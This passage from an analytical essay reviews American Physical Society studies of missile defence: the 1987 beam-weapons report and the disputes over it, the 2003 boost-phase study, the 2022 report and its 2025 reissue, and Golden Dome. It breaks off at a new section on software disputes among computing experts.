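Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues wrote in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* that there was too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible. Most of the crucial components needed to improve by several orders of magnitude, and learning enough for an informed decision would take at least a decade of intensive research. Patel told reporters that the group had not said whether "it" would work because nobody knew "what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

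Fairly simple physics explains why such large improvements were needed. The best time to attack a missile is the boost phase, when its rocket is burning and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. For most missiles of the time, this phase lasted up to five minutes. A laser in orbit, a thousand kilometres or more away, would have to heat a patch of the missile's skin until it failed.

What counts at that distance is the laser's brightness, the power it sends into a given cone of directions, in watts per steradian (the unit of solid angle). At a range R, a beam of brightness B delivers B/R² watts to each square metre. If F is the energy per square metre that destroys the missile, and t is the time the beam can stay on it, then the laser needs a brightness of

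B = F × R² / t

In the July 1987 issue of Physics and Society (1987), an APS newsletter, P. Craig wrote that 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimetre would burn through a booster. The lower figure is 10⁸ joules per square metre. Most of the designs that the study group saw had a range of about 2,000 kilometres. As for the time, Canavan assumed 1,000 missiles, 100 seconds in which to destroy them, and ten weapons within range at any moment. Each weapon then has one second per missile, and the required brightness is

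B = 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁶)² / 1 = 4 × 10²⁰ watts per steradian

A perfect laser beam has a brightness of P × A / λ², where P is its power, A is the area of the mirror that aims it and λ is its wavelength. A larger mirror or a shorter wavelength makes the beam spread less. In 1987 the chemical laser, which gets its energy from a reaction between gases such as hydrogen and fluorine, came closest to the required performance. The most powerful American one had produced a little over one megawatt, but the chemical laser's long wavelength made it less attractive as a weapon than some less developed types. The table shows how long several chemical lasers would need to deliver the lethal energy to one missile, assuming a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, perfect beams and no losses.

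| Laser power | Mirror diameter | Time at 2,000 km | Time at 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 2.4 m | 11 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 megawatt | 10 m | 37 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 5 megawatts | 4 m | 46 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 20 megawatts | 10 m | 1.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

The laser of 1987 was too weak by a factor of about 650 with a 2.4-metre mirror, the size of the Hubble Space Telescope's. A ten-metre mirror would reduce that factor to about 40, but the largest single mirrors in ground-based telescopes were about eight metres across. The beam from a ten-metre mirror would also make a spot only about half a metre wide at 2,000 kilometres, so the laser would have to aim to within a fraction of a millionth of a radian and then swing to the next missile almost at once.

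The brightness a beam weapon needs rises with the square of its range, so much depends on where the satellites are. In Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan calculated that 100 satellites orbiting at 500 kilometres would fire from an average of only 720 kilometres away, which cuts the required brightness almost eightfold. Bloembergen and Patel answered that satellites so low would be harder to protect, and that most of the designs they had seen placed satellites at about 1,000 kilometres.

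The two sides also considered different missiles. Wood and Canavan said a five-megawatt laser with a four-metre mirror would be very effective against existing Soviet missiles. By the formula above, that laser would need about six seconds per missile even at 720 kilometres, so they must have assumed missiles that were easier to burn through. The study group considered the missiles the Soviet Union might have by the time a defence was ready, perhaps with heat shields.

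Most of the other beam weapons were further from meeting their requirements. Excimer lasers, which fire short pulses of ultraviolet light, had reached about 10 kilojoules per pulse, and the group judged that a weapon would need 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. Experimenters had guided electron beams over 95 metres in a laboratory, but a weapon would have to guide them over more than 1,000 kilometres.

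Ground-based lasers would also have to work through the atmosphere. Correcting for turbulence would require mirrors with more than 10,000 adjustable elements, but tests had used fewer than 100. The group estimated that it would take five widely separated sites to have a 99.7 per cent chance of clear weather at one or more of them, which implies that a typical site would be unusable nearly a third of the time.

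### The alleged hundredfold errors

On 19 May 1987 critics of the study briefed House Republicans. The most eminent was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the APS who then chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee. His statement appears in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), along with a joint one by Wood and Canavan. Seitz called the report "not worthy of serious consideration". He said its errors were as large as a factor of 100 and always made a defence look harder than it was. He compared the decline in the society's publishing standards to that of German physics journals under the Nazis.

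The critics were right that the study's summary understated the power of chemical lasers. It put the best power achieved at just over 200 kilowatts, but a later chapter gave more than a megawatt. According to Physics Today (1987), an early draft had the correct figure, but SDIO had it changed during the security review. SDIO relented after the magazine Aviation Week printed the true number, and the group then corrected the chapter but forgot to correct the summary. SDIO maintained that it had commented only on classification. The group accepted that the power had to rise by a factor of 20, not 100, but added that the record-holding design could not be scaled up much further.

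Wood and Canavan found their largest discrepancy, a factor of 160, in the power needed from excimer lasers. The group had called for a gigawatt, but Wood and Canavan calculated six megawatts using formulas in the same report. Canavan had assumed that the beam would make a spot 10 centimetres in radius. At 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, that spot needs 1.6 megajoules, and the laser must emit about 6 because three quarters of the energy is lost on the way. The group's figure was 100 megajoules, 16 times as much. The remaining factor of 10 arises because Canavan divided the missiles among ten lasers, whereas the group assigned them all to one.

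The number of lasers does not affect the total power, so the real disagreement was over the factor of 16. Bloembergen and Patel explained that 10 centimetres was the smallest spot for a valid laboratory test. After passing through the atmosphere and bouncing off relay mirrors, the beam would make a spot of 30 centimetres to a metre. In the debate, Canavan gave no calculation of how a beam from the ground could stay narrower, so the group had the stronger argument on this point.

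But the group's reasoning was hard to follow. In June, Patel had given Physics Today a different answer, saying that the formula Canavan used was meant for X-rays and that the section's heading should have made this clear. The Lewis panel had similarly complained that WASH-1400 was hard to follow.

The dispute over free-electron lasers, which get their light from a beam of fast electrons, was similar. Wood and Canavan thought 10 megawatts of electricity would run one, but they meant a small laser in orbit. The group had said a gigawatt of laser power was needed, and it meant a single large laser on the ground. Fifty of Canavan's four-megawatt lasers would produce 200 megawatts. Bloembergen and Patel multiplied this by at least five to allow for the longer path through the air and the relay mirrors, which gives at least a gigawatt. They said SDIO's own designers had ruled out using many small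 ground lasers, but SDIO told a House hearing in September that there was no basis for assuming a single ground laser.

On particle beams, the critics had a stronger case. They multiplied a current of 0.1 amperes by 100 million volts to get a beam of 10 megawatts, which would need about 30 megawatts of electricity. The report's figure was a gigawatt. In its reply, the group estimated 200 megawatts, within a range of 100 to 1,000, and it reworded the passage before the report appeared in the journal Reviews of Modern Physics. Canavan then used a higher beam energy that the group preferred and got about 80 megawatts. The report's original figure was therefore the top of a wide range, and the group's revised estimate was still two or three times Canavan's.

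Both sides had to make concessions about how much electricity satellites would need between battles. The group had given a figure of 100 to 700 kilowatts, while Wood and Canavan said that even the largest satellites would use little more than 10. SDIO's own estimate was about 50.

Wood and Canavan emphasized that every error was on the pessimistic side. They suggested that physicists who already believed missile defence was very hard might not have checked results that agreed with them. That is a real danger in any such study, but the pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The critics were looking for pessimistic errors, and the clearest one came out of the government's own review. The disputes over excimer and free-electron lasers were both about how to build a ground-based system, so they were largely the same disagreement.

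The critics also attacked the report's review process. The APS had not used anonymous referees, and the critics said at least four of the six reviewers had public or private doubts about SDI. They thought the group should have asked SDIO for technical comments before publication, as the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, did with the agencies it examined. This was a reasonable suggestion. SDIO had the text for seven months and might have caught the error about chemical lasers if the group had asked for technical comments.

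Some of the other charges were weaker. Edward Teller, best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, said that the APS had refused to publish SDI scientists' arguments alongside the report. Bloembergen answered in *Letters* that these scientists had always been free to submit manuscripts. In November Physics Today printed the debate with Canavan on ten technical issues, but Seitz had wanted it published alongside the report. In The Scientist in September, Robert Park of the APS criticised Seitz's testimony. Seitz replied in *The APS Report* that the merits of SDI would emerge as the work went on, given enough money and support.

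### The ten-year estimate

SDIO itself criticized the report more mildly than its supporters did. It praised the technical chapters and said it would measure its progress against them. But it called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic" and said the research had advanced since the group wrote them.

SDIO's examples of progress were fairly weak evidence. It had operated a free-electron laser in visible light, but it gave no figure for the laser's average power, which the group thought had to reach a gigawatt. It had also run the full current of a particle beam through a five-million-volt accelerator. The group called for a few hundred million volts, and SDIO described the remaining step as a "modest extrapolation".

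SDIO had a better argument against the ten-year figure, which was that the body of the report contained no analysis to support any particular timetable. Petras Avizonis, a co-author who ran laser research at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, more or less agreed. He told the Albuquerque Tribune that a single figure for all the technologies was a tremendous overgeneralisation, and that the group had not tried to work out timetables in any detail. He also said that it had found no law of physics that ruled the weapons out. The group could calculate how far the lasers fell short of the required performance, but it had to use judgement to estimate how long reaching that performance would take.

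The critics did not think ten years was too long. Wood and Canavan said such timescales surprised nobody in the field. Holmes (1987), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that SDI scientists had always expected some beam weapons to take at least a decade.

Holmes objected mainly to the report's scope. The group had not assessed kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. These were the weapons the administration hoped to deploy in the 1990s, and Holmes was right that the study had little bearing on them. Pake had told the Council the same, explaining that SDIO changed its emphasis during the study. The group had also left out the software for running a battle, which computing experts were arguing about separately.

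Holmes was less fair when he said the report had no serious analysis of the Soviet threat or of countermeasures. The report had a chapter on Soviet missiles and another on whether a defence would survive attack, and the government had cut some of the detail on countermeasures. A month later, in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987), Holmes asked the APS to withdraw the whole report, partly because Wood and Canavan claimed that the group had overrated fast-burning rockets, which finish their boost low in the atmosphere. By November Canavan saw no significant disagreement on that point.

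### The Council's own opinion

On 24 April 1987, the day after the report came out, the APS Council adopted a statement about SDI as a whole. It summarized the study's findings and then went well beyond them. The Council wrote that even a few nuclear weapons getting through would cause unprecedented suffering, and that an effective defence was probably decades away, if it was possible at all. It said there should be "no early commitment" to deploying any part of SDI.

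The Council noted that its statement was separate from the study and broader. But the Council had no technical study of kinetic weapons, the only ones anyone proposed to deploy soon. Wood and Canavan made this point to Congress and asked whether a Council with such views could have chosen the study group and its reviewers impartially. Seitz called the statement political. Critics had until then disputed technical details such as spot sizes and power levels, but the statement allowed them to question the society's motives.

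Fourteen of the study's seventeen participants, including both chairmen, were unhappy too, and signed an open letter to the society's president, Val Fitch. In Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987), *The APS Council and the DEW study*, they objected that the Council had put a summary of their work on the same page as its own opinions, and had associated them with "matters neither we nor they studied".

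Richard Wilson, who had chaired the 1985 reactor study, wrote in to support them. When he reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its chairman asked him four times whether to change the rules on emergency planning. Each time Wilson replied that the study group had not examined the question in detail, though members would gladly give their personal opinions the next day. He then did not share his own views on nuclear power publicly for six months, and believed that more people read the report as a result.

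Fitch replied that the Council had been planning a statement for more than two years and had deliberately waited for the study. He said the timing was accidental because one of the Council's infrequent meetings fell just after the Pentagon cleared the report. He conceded that it might have been better not to repeat the group's findings.

The statement probably did little harm with the general public. Fitch had seen only one mention of it in the press, while the study was on the front page of the New York Times. Wilson said several of his contacts in Washington had paid attention to the report and ignored the statement. The statement mainly gave people who already disliked the findings a reason to dismiss the report without addressing its calculations.

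### Budgets and weapons after 1987

SDI's budget was already in trouble when the study appeared. Three days after the release, a New York Times editorial said that Congress expected to halve the administration's request, and treated the physicists' report as a separate setback. By June, according to Physics Today, both houses were determined to cut the 1988 request by at least $2 billion. Congress had other reasons for the cuts, though the study may have made them easier to defend.

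Democrats, many of whom opposed SDI, won control of the Senate in November 1986. The following month James Schlesinger, a Republican former defence secretary, called the programme "half Buck Rogers, half P. T. Barnum" (Physics Today, 1987). In March 1987 Senate staff produced a critical review of SDI for two senators. Legislators who wanted to spend less on SDI therefore already had plenty of criticism to quote.

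The shift away from beam weapons also began before the report came out. SDIO was by then emphasising kinetic interceptors and had largely limited lasers and particle beams to distinguishing warheads from decoys. Officials had the study group's draft from September 1986, so it could have influenced them, but the wish for early deployment is enough to explain the shift, since kinetic weapons were closer to being ready. Bloembergen and Patel cited the fact that SDIO had demoted the excimer laser to a backup technology as support for their assessment. Canavan replied that by then every beam weapon was a backup to kinetic ones, and that budgets showed only what was popular.

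The forecasts are easier to judge. The study group foresaw no substantial use of beam weapons in missile defence before 2000. Wood and Canavan thought there was a reasonable chance of an effective defence within a decade, at moderate cost. Two decades later the United States still had no operational high-energy laser, and its only programme for attacking missiles in the boost phase with an aircraft-mounted laser was behind schedule. The group was much closer to the truth, but this was not quite a fair test, because Congress had cut the funding and the Soviet Union, whose missiles the weapons were meant to stop, had dissolved in 1991.

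## How did later missile defence studies fare without classified access?

After its 1987 report on beam weapons, the APS assessed missile defence twice more, both times using unclassified material. These studies therefore avoided the long security review that had delayed the 1987 report. The first, published in 2003, withstood criticism fairly well. The society withdrew the second, published in February 2022, because of errors. It released a corrected version in February 2025, three months before President Trump announced the Golden Dome missile defence system.

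### The time budget for hitting a rising missile

The Bush administration hoped to destroy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the boost phase. It was developing an airborne laser and interceptors, rockets that release a small "kill vehicle" to collide with the missile. According to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003), the administration requested more than $600 million for this work in 2004. Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois and Daniel Kleppner of MIT led a twelve-member APS group that studied the question for about two years. Because the group used only unclassified information, a journal could print its full 476-page report, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*. But existing public analyses did not go far enough, so the group had to do a great deal of original research.

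Its most important result was an estimate of how much time a defence would have to intercept a missile. The group modelled a liquid-fuelled ICBM that burns for 240 seconds and a solid-fuelled one that burns for 170. It assumed that satellites would first detect a missile at an altitude of about 7 kilometres, above most thick cloud. The defence must then track the missile long enough to work out roughly where it is going. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) gives the earliest firing times from the group's simulations as 65 seconds after launch for a liquid-fuelled missile and 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled one.

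That leaves 175 and 125 seconds before the engines burn out. The interceptor must arrive slightly sooner, because a missile can be fast enough to reach some targets before it has used all its fuel. The group therefore allowed the interceptor less than 170 seconds of flight against a liquid-fuelled missile and less than 120 against a solid-fuelled one. A defence would have no time to fire again after seeing that it had missed.

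The distance an interceptor can cover depends on its top speed, v, and on how long it takes to reach that speed. If it accelerates steadily for b seconds and then coasts, it averages half its top speed while accelerating, so after t seconds it has travelled

d = v × (t − b/2)

An interceptor that takes 40 seconds to reach 5 kilometres per second covers 750 kilometres in 170 seconds, but only 500 in 120. These figures ignore gravity and air resistance, which would shorten both distances. A North Korean missile aimed at the United States would fly inland over China, so interceptors based at sea or in South Korea would have to chase it. If the defence spends 30 seconds confirming a detection, each interceptor loses another 150 kilometres of reach.

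The group concluded that interceptors on land, ships or aircraft might protect the whole country from liquid-fuelled missiles if they were much faster than those usually proposed. They were unlikely to be practical against solid-fuelled missiles. US intelligence thought that North Korea and Iran could deploy solid-fuelled ICBMs within a decade, so a defence that could stop only liquid-fuelled ones might be obsolete by the time it was ready. The laser would also be less effective against solid-fuelled missiles, which resist heat better. Even a successful hit could leave a live warhead falling on a populated area short of its target.

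### A thousand interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in space avoid the basing problem, because satellites can pass over China. But each satellite spends only a few minutes within range of a launch site, and the attacker chooses when to fire. The group estimated that a defence against a single missile would need a thousand or more interceptors. To put them in orbit, the United States would have to launch five to ten times as much into space as it did at the time.

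A rough calculation gives a similar number. The group found that a top speed of 4 kilometres per second minimised the total weight of the system. If such an interceptor accelerates for 40 seconds, the formula above gives it a reach of 400 kilometres in 120 seconds, so it can guard a circle of about 500,000 square kilometres. Satellites in orbits tilted at 45 degrees to the equator pass over a band of about 360 million square kilometres, roughly 720 times that area. Because the satellites cannot stay perfectly spaced, covering the band without gaps takes about twice as many, or some 1,500. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) used the 2003 study's method and got 1,600 for a solid-fuelled missile of this kind.

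The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so halving the reach quadruples the number of interceptors needed. This makes the estimate very sensitive to small delays.

### Garwin's and Levi's objections

Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the device for the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, thought the study was excellent but its summary too gloomy. Garwin (2004), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, pointed out that one of the few attacks a defence might stop, a liquid-fuelled missile launched from North Korea, was also the most likely. He had long proposed basing 14-ton interceptors on ships or on land near North Korea. He thought the Pentagon could deploy them within four years and then expect at least several years of protection. He also suggested putting radar on aircraft flying at 12 kilometres, where it would have a line of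 sight to the ground 400 kilometres away. This might add tens of seconds to the time available.

In the same exchange, Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) replied that Garwin's interceptor would reach an impressive 8.5 kilometres per second but would take 100 seconds to do so. They estimated that this would shorten its range by several hundred kilometres. By the formula above, it would cover about 1,020 kilometres in 170 seconds, against 1,275 if it reached that speed in 40 seconds. They added that radar would improve on the satellites they had assumed only if it was within 300 kilometres of every launch site, so the aircraft would have to fly over enemy territory or very close to the coast.

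Michael Levi (2004) of the Brookings Institution challenged the firing times. He argued that a defence need not wait to learn a missile's direction, because it could save 15 to 20 seconds by firing several interceptors at once towards different possible tracks. Kleppner and his co-authors answered that satellites also detect fires, fighter jets, short-range missiles and sunlight glinting off clouds. A defence that fired at the first sign of a launch would waste interceptors on false alarms, and an enemy could use up the rest with cheap rockets.

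Levi also thought the report contradicted itself. He quoted its statement that an interceptor with a speed of 6.5 kilometres per second could defend against solid-fuelled North Korean missiles. The authors restored the rest of the sentence, which added that it could defend Boston only if fired from very close to the coast with no delay, and this clearly answered his objection. Later work has given more support to Levi's idea of firing early. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), who had both served on the later APS study, simulated interceptors that take off before the defence knows the missile's exact path and correct their course on the way. They found that this could substantially reduce the number needed in orbit. But they left for future work the problem of reliable early detection, which had been the main objection to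 Levi's proposal in 2004.

Garwin and the APS group mostly agreed on the physics. They disagreed about how much margin a defence needs and whether a few years of protection against one country would be worthwhile. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017 and a solid-fuelled one in April 2023. Its main liquid-fuelled missile, the Hwasong-15, burns for about 289 seconds, compared with the 240 seconds the group had assumed. If Garwin's system had worked, it might have been useful for nearly six years before the first solid-fuelled test, roughly as long as he had promised. The group was right that solid-fuelled missiles would come, but the missiles took twice as long to arrive as the intelligence estimates had allowed.

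### Too late for the budget

Two weeks before the study's release in July 2003, APS president Myriam Sarachik wrote to the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. According to Physics Today's *Boost Intercept Study Completed*, she said the technical analysis should be useful to Congress and the Defense Department. The study's leaders, who had evidently learned from the trouble over the Council's 1987 statement, declined to say whether the programme was a waste of money.

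Peter Zimmerman, who advised Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the report "rock-solid" but wished it had come sooner. The 2004 budget was essentially settled by the time it appeared. Zimmerman said there would have been hearings if the report had come out before the November 2002 elections, when the Democrats lost the Senate. The APS had originally planned a smaller study that would have finished about a year earlier, but it added the airborne laser and space-based interceptors, and the study group had more original work to do than it expected. The extra work delayed the report but made it harder to attack.

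The group had briefed the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency in October 2002. After publication, the agency said it was studying the report but still believed that boost-phase technology had "great potential". A few weeks later, some newspapers reported that the Pentagon had suspended work on space-based interceptors. Two of the excerpts collected by APS News call the timing no coincidence. Neither cites an official who gave the study as a reason, and one attributes the suspension to technological difficulties, which the Pentagon could have found without the study.

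The Pentagon cancelled its main boost-phase rocket, the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, in 2009. Lamb later suggested that the study had helped draw sceptical attention to boost-phase systems that were eventually cancelled. It probably gave sceptics better arguments. But it is hard to establish how much the study contributed to the decision, because six years had passed since it appeared, a new administration had taken office, and the programme had developed problems of its own.

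### What experts with secret data found

Two later groups had official backing and more access. In 2010 Congress told the Defense Department to commission a study from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, often on secret matters. JASON was to assess whether US defences could distinguish warheads from other objects in space. The National Academies then carried out a wider review, also at Congress's request, and reported in 2012.

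Both concerned the midcourse phase, the 20 to 30 minutes in which a warhead coasts through space after its rocket has burned out. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from ICBMs, tries to hit warheads during this phase. There is no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon, a piece of insulation and a heavy warhead all follow the same path, and an attacker can hide the warhead among decoys. The National Academies panel called telling warheads from decoys the most formidable challenge for midcourse defence and found that the US system lacked features "long known to maximize the effectiveness" of such a defence. It also advised the Pentagon to stop funding boost-phase systems.

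In a study ordered by Congress, JASON recommended that the Missile Defense Agency give government laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge of its programmes so that they could challenge them. The agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary of the study, which became public in 2017.

Classified access did not settle the argument about boost-phase defence either. The physicists George Lewis and Theodore Postol criticised the National Academies' analysis for assuming a slow interceptor and a missile that burned too quickly. In an article that SpaceNews reported, they said these assumptions together cut the range of a defence by a factor of three to four. Both assumptions were modelling choices that an outsider could dispute without seeing classified documents.

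### The 2022 report

In 2020 the Missile Defense Agency proposed to back up the existing system with two others designed to intercept shorter-range missiles, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's THAAD. The APS set up another study group under Lamb. His co-chairs were James Wells of the University of Michigan and Laura Grego of MIT, who was on leave from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The thirteen members also included Frank von Hippel, from the 1975 reactor study, and Philip Coyle of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

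Thomas (2022), in *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*, reported that this study, unlike its predecessors, drew mainly on published documents and did not attempt extensive analysis of its own. Wells wanted a single report short enough for citizens and policymakers to read. The report ran to 54 pages, about a ninth of the length of the 2003 study.

The group considered an attack by one North Korean missile or by ten in quick succession. It concluded that current defences had little ability to stop such an attack and probably would not improve much within 15 years. It criticised the tests of the midcourse system because the decoys were too easy to recognise and no test had included several missiles at once. A spokesperson for the Missile Defense Agency pointed to recent successes in "operationally realistic scenarios".

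Within days of the report's release, Isaacs and Hickey (2022) welcomed it in *The Emperor's New Missile Defense*, writing that it corroborated the criticisms made by their advocacy group, the Council for a Livable World. The group had long opposed spending large sums on defences against long-range missiles.

At a webinar, an audience member raised the objection that the agency had dismissed earlier outside studies because they were written without access to classified information. Lamb replied that his group had relied on the 2012 National Academies report, which was written with that access. The group had also used annual reports by the Pentagon's testing office and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress.

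Lamb's answer is a good one for the midcourse system. If experts with secret data found a basic weakness, and more recent official reports contained no sign of a fix, outsiders could reasonably conclude that it was still there. But the National Academies report was ten years old, and sensors might have been secretly improved since then. The answer matters less for boost-phase defence, where the main limits are speed, distance and time. The group made its mistakes in the boost-phase section.

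### The errors and the withdrawal

In 2018 Garwin and Postol proposed putting fast interceptors on Predator B drones that would circle outside North Korean airspace. They said the system needed no new technology and could be ready in 2020 (Aftergood, 2018, *An Airborne Defense Against North Korean ICBMs?*). The APS group judged the idea impractical.

Garwin and Postol were apparently the first to find a serious error in that assessment. In *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States*, Garwin (2022) wrote that the group had presented results for an interceptor with a speed of 5 kilometres per second, but the interceptor it had modelled could not reach 4. He and Postol showed the difference to congressional staff and at least one member of Congress on 27 May 2022. Garwin left open whether the mistake was deliberate, and gave no evidence that it was.

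The difference in speed mattered a great deal. An interceptor fired 65 seconds after a Hwasong-15 launches has 195 seconds to reach the missile if it is to hit it 260 seconds after launch. If the interceptor accelerates for 50 seconds, it covers about 850 kilometres at a top speed of 5 kilometres per second and 680 at a top speed of 4. That 170-kilometre difference can determine whether a drone can stay out of range of North Korean air defences.

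The society publicly acknowledged the problem on 19 September 2022. The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022) reported that the errors "downplayed the effectiveness of a novel plan" for shooting down missiles. The society confirmed two errors in the boost-phase section in a statement reproduced on a blog about the Livermore laboratory, *American Physical Society's response* (2023). The society did not describe the errors or credit Garwin and Postol. Garwin's account covers only one of the two errors.

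The society's statement said that nine independent experts had reviewed the report before the Council approved it. It is unclear why they missed a wrong speed, but one likely reason is that the report was short and meant mainly to summarise other people's work, so reviewers had less cause to repeat its calculations. Garwin and Postol had good reason to repeat them, because the report had rejected their proposal. Asking them for technical comments on the draft might have caught the error. Critics of the 1987 study had wanted its authors to seek comments from SDIO in the same way.

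The APS handled the correction fairly openly. It took the entire report off its website, told key staff in Congress and the administration, and recruited another expert to check the revised version. But the replacement took nearly two and a half years to appear. Until then, anyone citing the group's findings on the midcourse system also had to explain the withdrawal, even though the errors did not concern those findings. Garwin himself considered that system ineffective because of countermeasures. The APS adopted its policy statement on missile defence in November 2022, while the report was still offline.

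### What changed in the reissue

The reissued report lists ten authors. Von Hippel is no longer among them, though the group thanks him for his contributions. Four of the ten had first published new boost-phase calculations in a journal, and the society issued a technical supplement with the weights, burn times and speeds of the missiles and interceptors. It also defined the interceptor's speed as its actual speed at burnout after a vertical launch from an altitude of 15 kilometres, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Readers can now repeat the calculation to check for errors like the one in 2022.

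The new results partly support Garwin and Postol. If North Korean air defences reach 100 kilometres out to sea, drones could patrol a strip off the coast from which interceptors travelling at 5 kilometres per second could catch a Hwasong-15 bound for anywhere in the continental United States. If the defences reach 200 kilometres, that strip almost disappears. Interceptors travelling at 4 kilometres per second could not protect the northeast in either case. The conclusion therefore depended on interceptor speed, which the group got wrong in 2022.

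Even this result favours the defence, since it allows no time to decide whether to fire. A delay of 30 seconds would reduce the interceptor's reach by about 120 kilometres. The faster interceptor also carries a kill vehicle weighing 35 kilograms. According to the supplement, the modellers chose this weight without checking whether so light a vehicle could do the job.

Garwin had also objected to the choice of 260 seconds as the deadline for a hit. A hit by then would keep the warhead from landing anywhere in the United States, including Alaska, whatever its course. He said that if the missile were headed for Boston, a hit at 285 seconds would also keep the warhead off US soil. He argued that calculating these times was a technical matter but deciding which one to require was not. The group replied in its new report that waiting longer would help little, because by then the interceptor is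 chasing an accelerating missile further inland. This weakens Garwin's objection, but the deadline still has to be chosen.

North Korea had meanwhile made the drones less useful. Garwin observed in October 2022 that it had not yet tested a solid-fuelled ICBM, but six months later it launched the Hwasong-18, which burns for only about 170 seconds. To protect Boston, a defence would have to hit the missile within 145 seconds of launch, leaving 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. Lamb and colleagues found no safe place from which even the faster interceptor could hit it in time if it took off from north-central North Korea. Their overall conclusion about boost-phase defence remained negative, but it now rested largely on a missile that was not publicly known when the first version came out.

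### Golden Dome

Space-based interceptors are the most ambitious part of Golden Dome, which Trump announced on 20 May 2025. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) described companies lining up to build a huge constellation of weapons that do not yet exist. The reissued APS report estimates how many interceptors such a system would need against North Korea alone.

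| Attack | Interceptors needed with no delay | Interceptors needed with a 30-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid-fuelled) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid-fuelled) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are for a system that does not defend Alaska or the northernmost US cities and whose interceptors all work perfectly. The group did not assess defences against Russia or China, which have more missiles and better ways of evading interception. Priedhorsky and Wells noted that such powerful adversaries were the reason interest in space-based interceptors had revived.

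Supporters think circumstances have changed. Stone (2026), in *A response to the opponents of space-based interceptors in Golden Dome*, argued that the threat was no longer hypothetical and that the United States might at last have the technology and political will to meet it. Defense News' *As missile threats grow, don't give up on boost-phase defense* (2022) had earlier cited cheaper satellites and launches, better drones and progress with lasers in support of boost-phase defence.

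The argument about cost is the strongest of these. Using prices from the 2012 National Academies report, the APS group estimated that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. But it also reported that SpaceX was building and launching Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million a tonne, less than a tenth of the price the group had assumed. At that rate, the 3,300 tonnes of interceptors and supporting equipment would cost about $10 billion. An interceptor would probably cost more per tonne than a communications satellite, and the group knew of no Pentagon programme that had achieved such savings across a whole system. Even at Starlink's prices, each extra Hwasong-15 in an attack would require another 550 interceptors, which would cost about $1 billion, or 50 times the group's estimate of about $20 million for the missile.

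Firing earlier would also reduce the number of interceptors needed. If they could take off as soon as satellites detected a Hwasong-18, 15 seconds sooner than the APS group assumed, their reach would grow from about 400 to 460 kilometres and the number needed would fall by about a quarter. An attack by ten missiles would still require some 12,000 interceptors. Lasers are further from being practical. The 2003 study estimated that a laser weapon would need about 3 megawatts, and the Navy was installing 60-kilowatt lasers on some destroyers when the reissued report came out.

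Advocates of missile defence also point to Israel's success against rockets and missiles. Lamb and his co-authors estimated that, in Iran's attack of April 2024, Israel and the United States stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles that had not already failed. That was a success against conventional warheads aimed at air bases. But if ten nuclear missiles were fired, a defence with an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one would have only about an 11 per cent chance of stopping them all.

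Whether a missile defence is good enough to build is partly a political question. The 2022 Missile Defense Review, the Pentagon's statement of policy, listed aims such as making an attacker less certain of success and limiting the damage if deterrence failed. An imperfect system might achieve those aims. The APS group recognised this argument but left it outside its study. It judged systems by whether they could prevent the destruction that even one warhead would cause. Supporters of Golden Dome can therefore accept many of the group's calculations and still want the system built.

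The reissue also commented more freely on policy than the 2003 report. It said that the drawbacks of the existing midcourse programme outweighed its potential benefits, and warned that weapons in orbit would encourage an arms race. These judgements may be sound, but reaching them requires weighing military and diplomatic aims that the group had said it would not examine.

Two of the study's leaders have since made their case to a wider audience under their own names. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) attacked the plan on grounds close to those of the APS report, and *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) followed three weeks later. Lamb and Grego are entitled to their views, and they waited much longer than Richard Wilson, who stayed silent for six months after his reactor study. But anyone who wants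 to dismiss the report can now cite their opposition to the programme, just as critics in 1987 cited the Council's statement.

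## Have computing experts been able to settle similar disputes?

AI models are software, so past arguments about software may be a better guide to disputes about AI than arguments about lasers. The 1987 APS study of beam weapons did not cover the software needed to run a missile defence. Computing experts had been arguing about that software in public since 1985, and in 1994 the ACM, the largest computing society, took up a dispute over encryption.

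### Parnas's resignation

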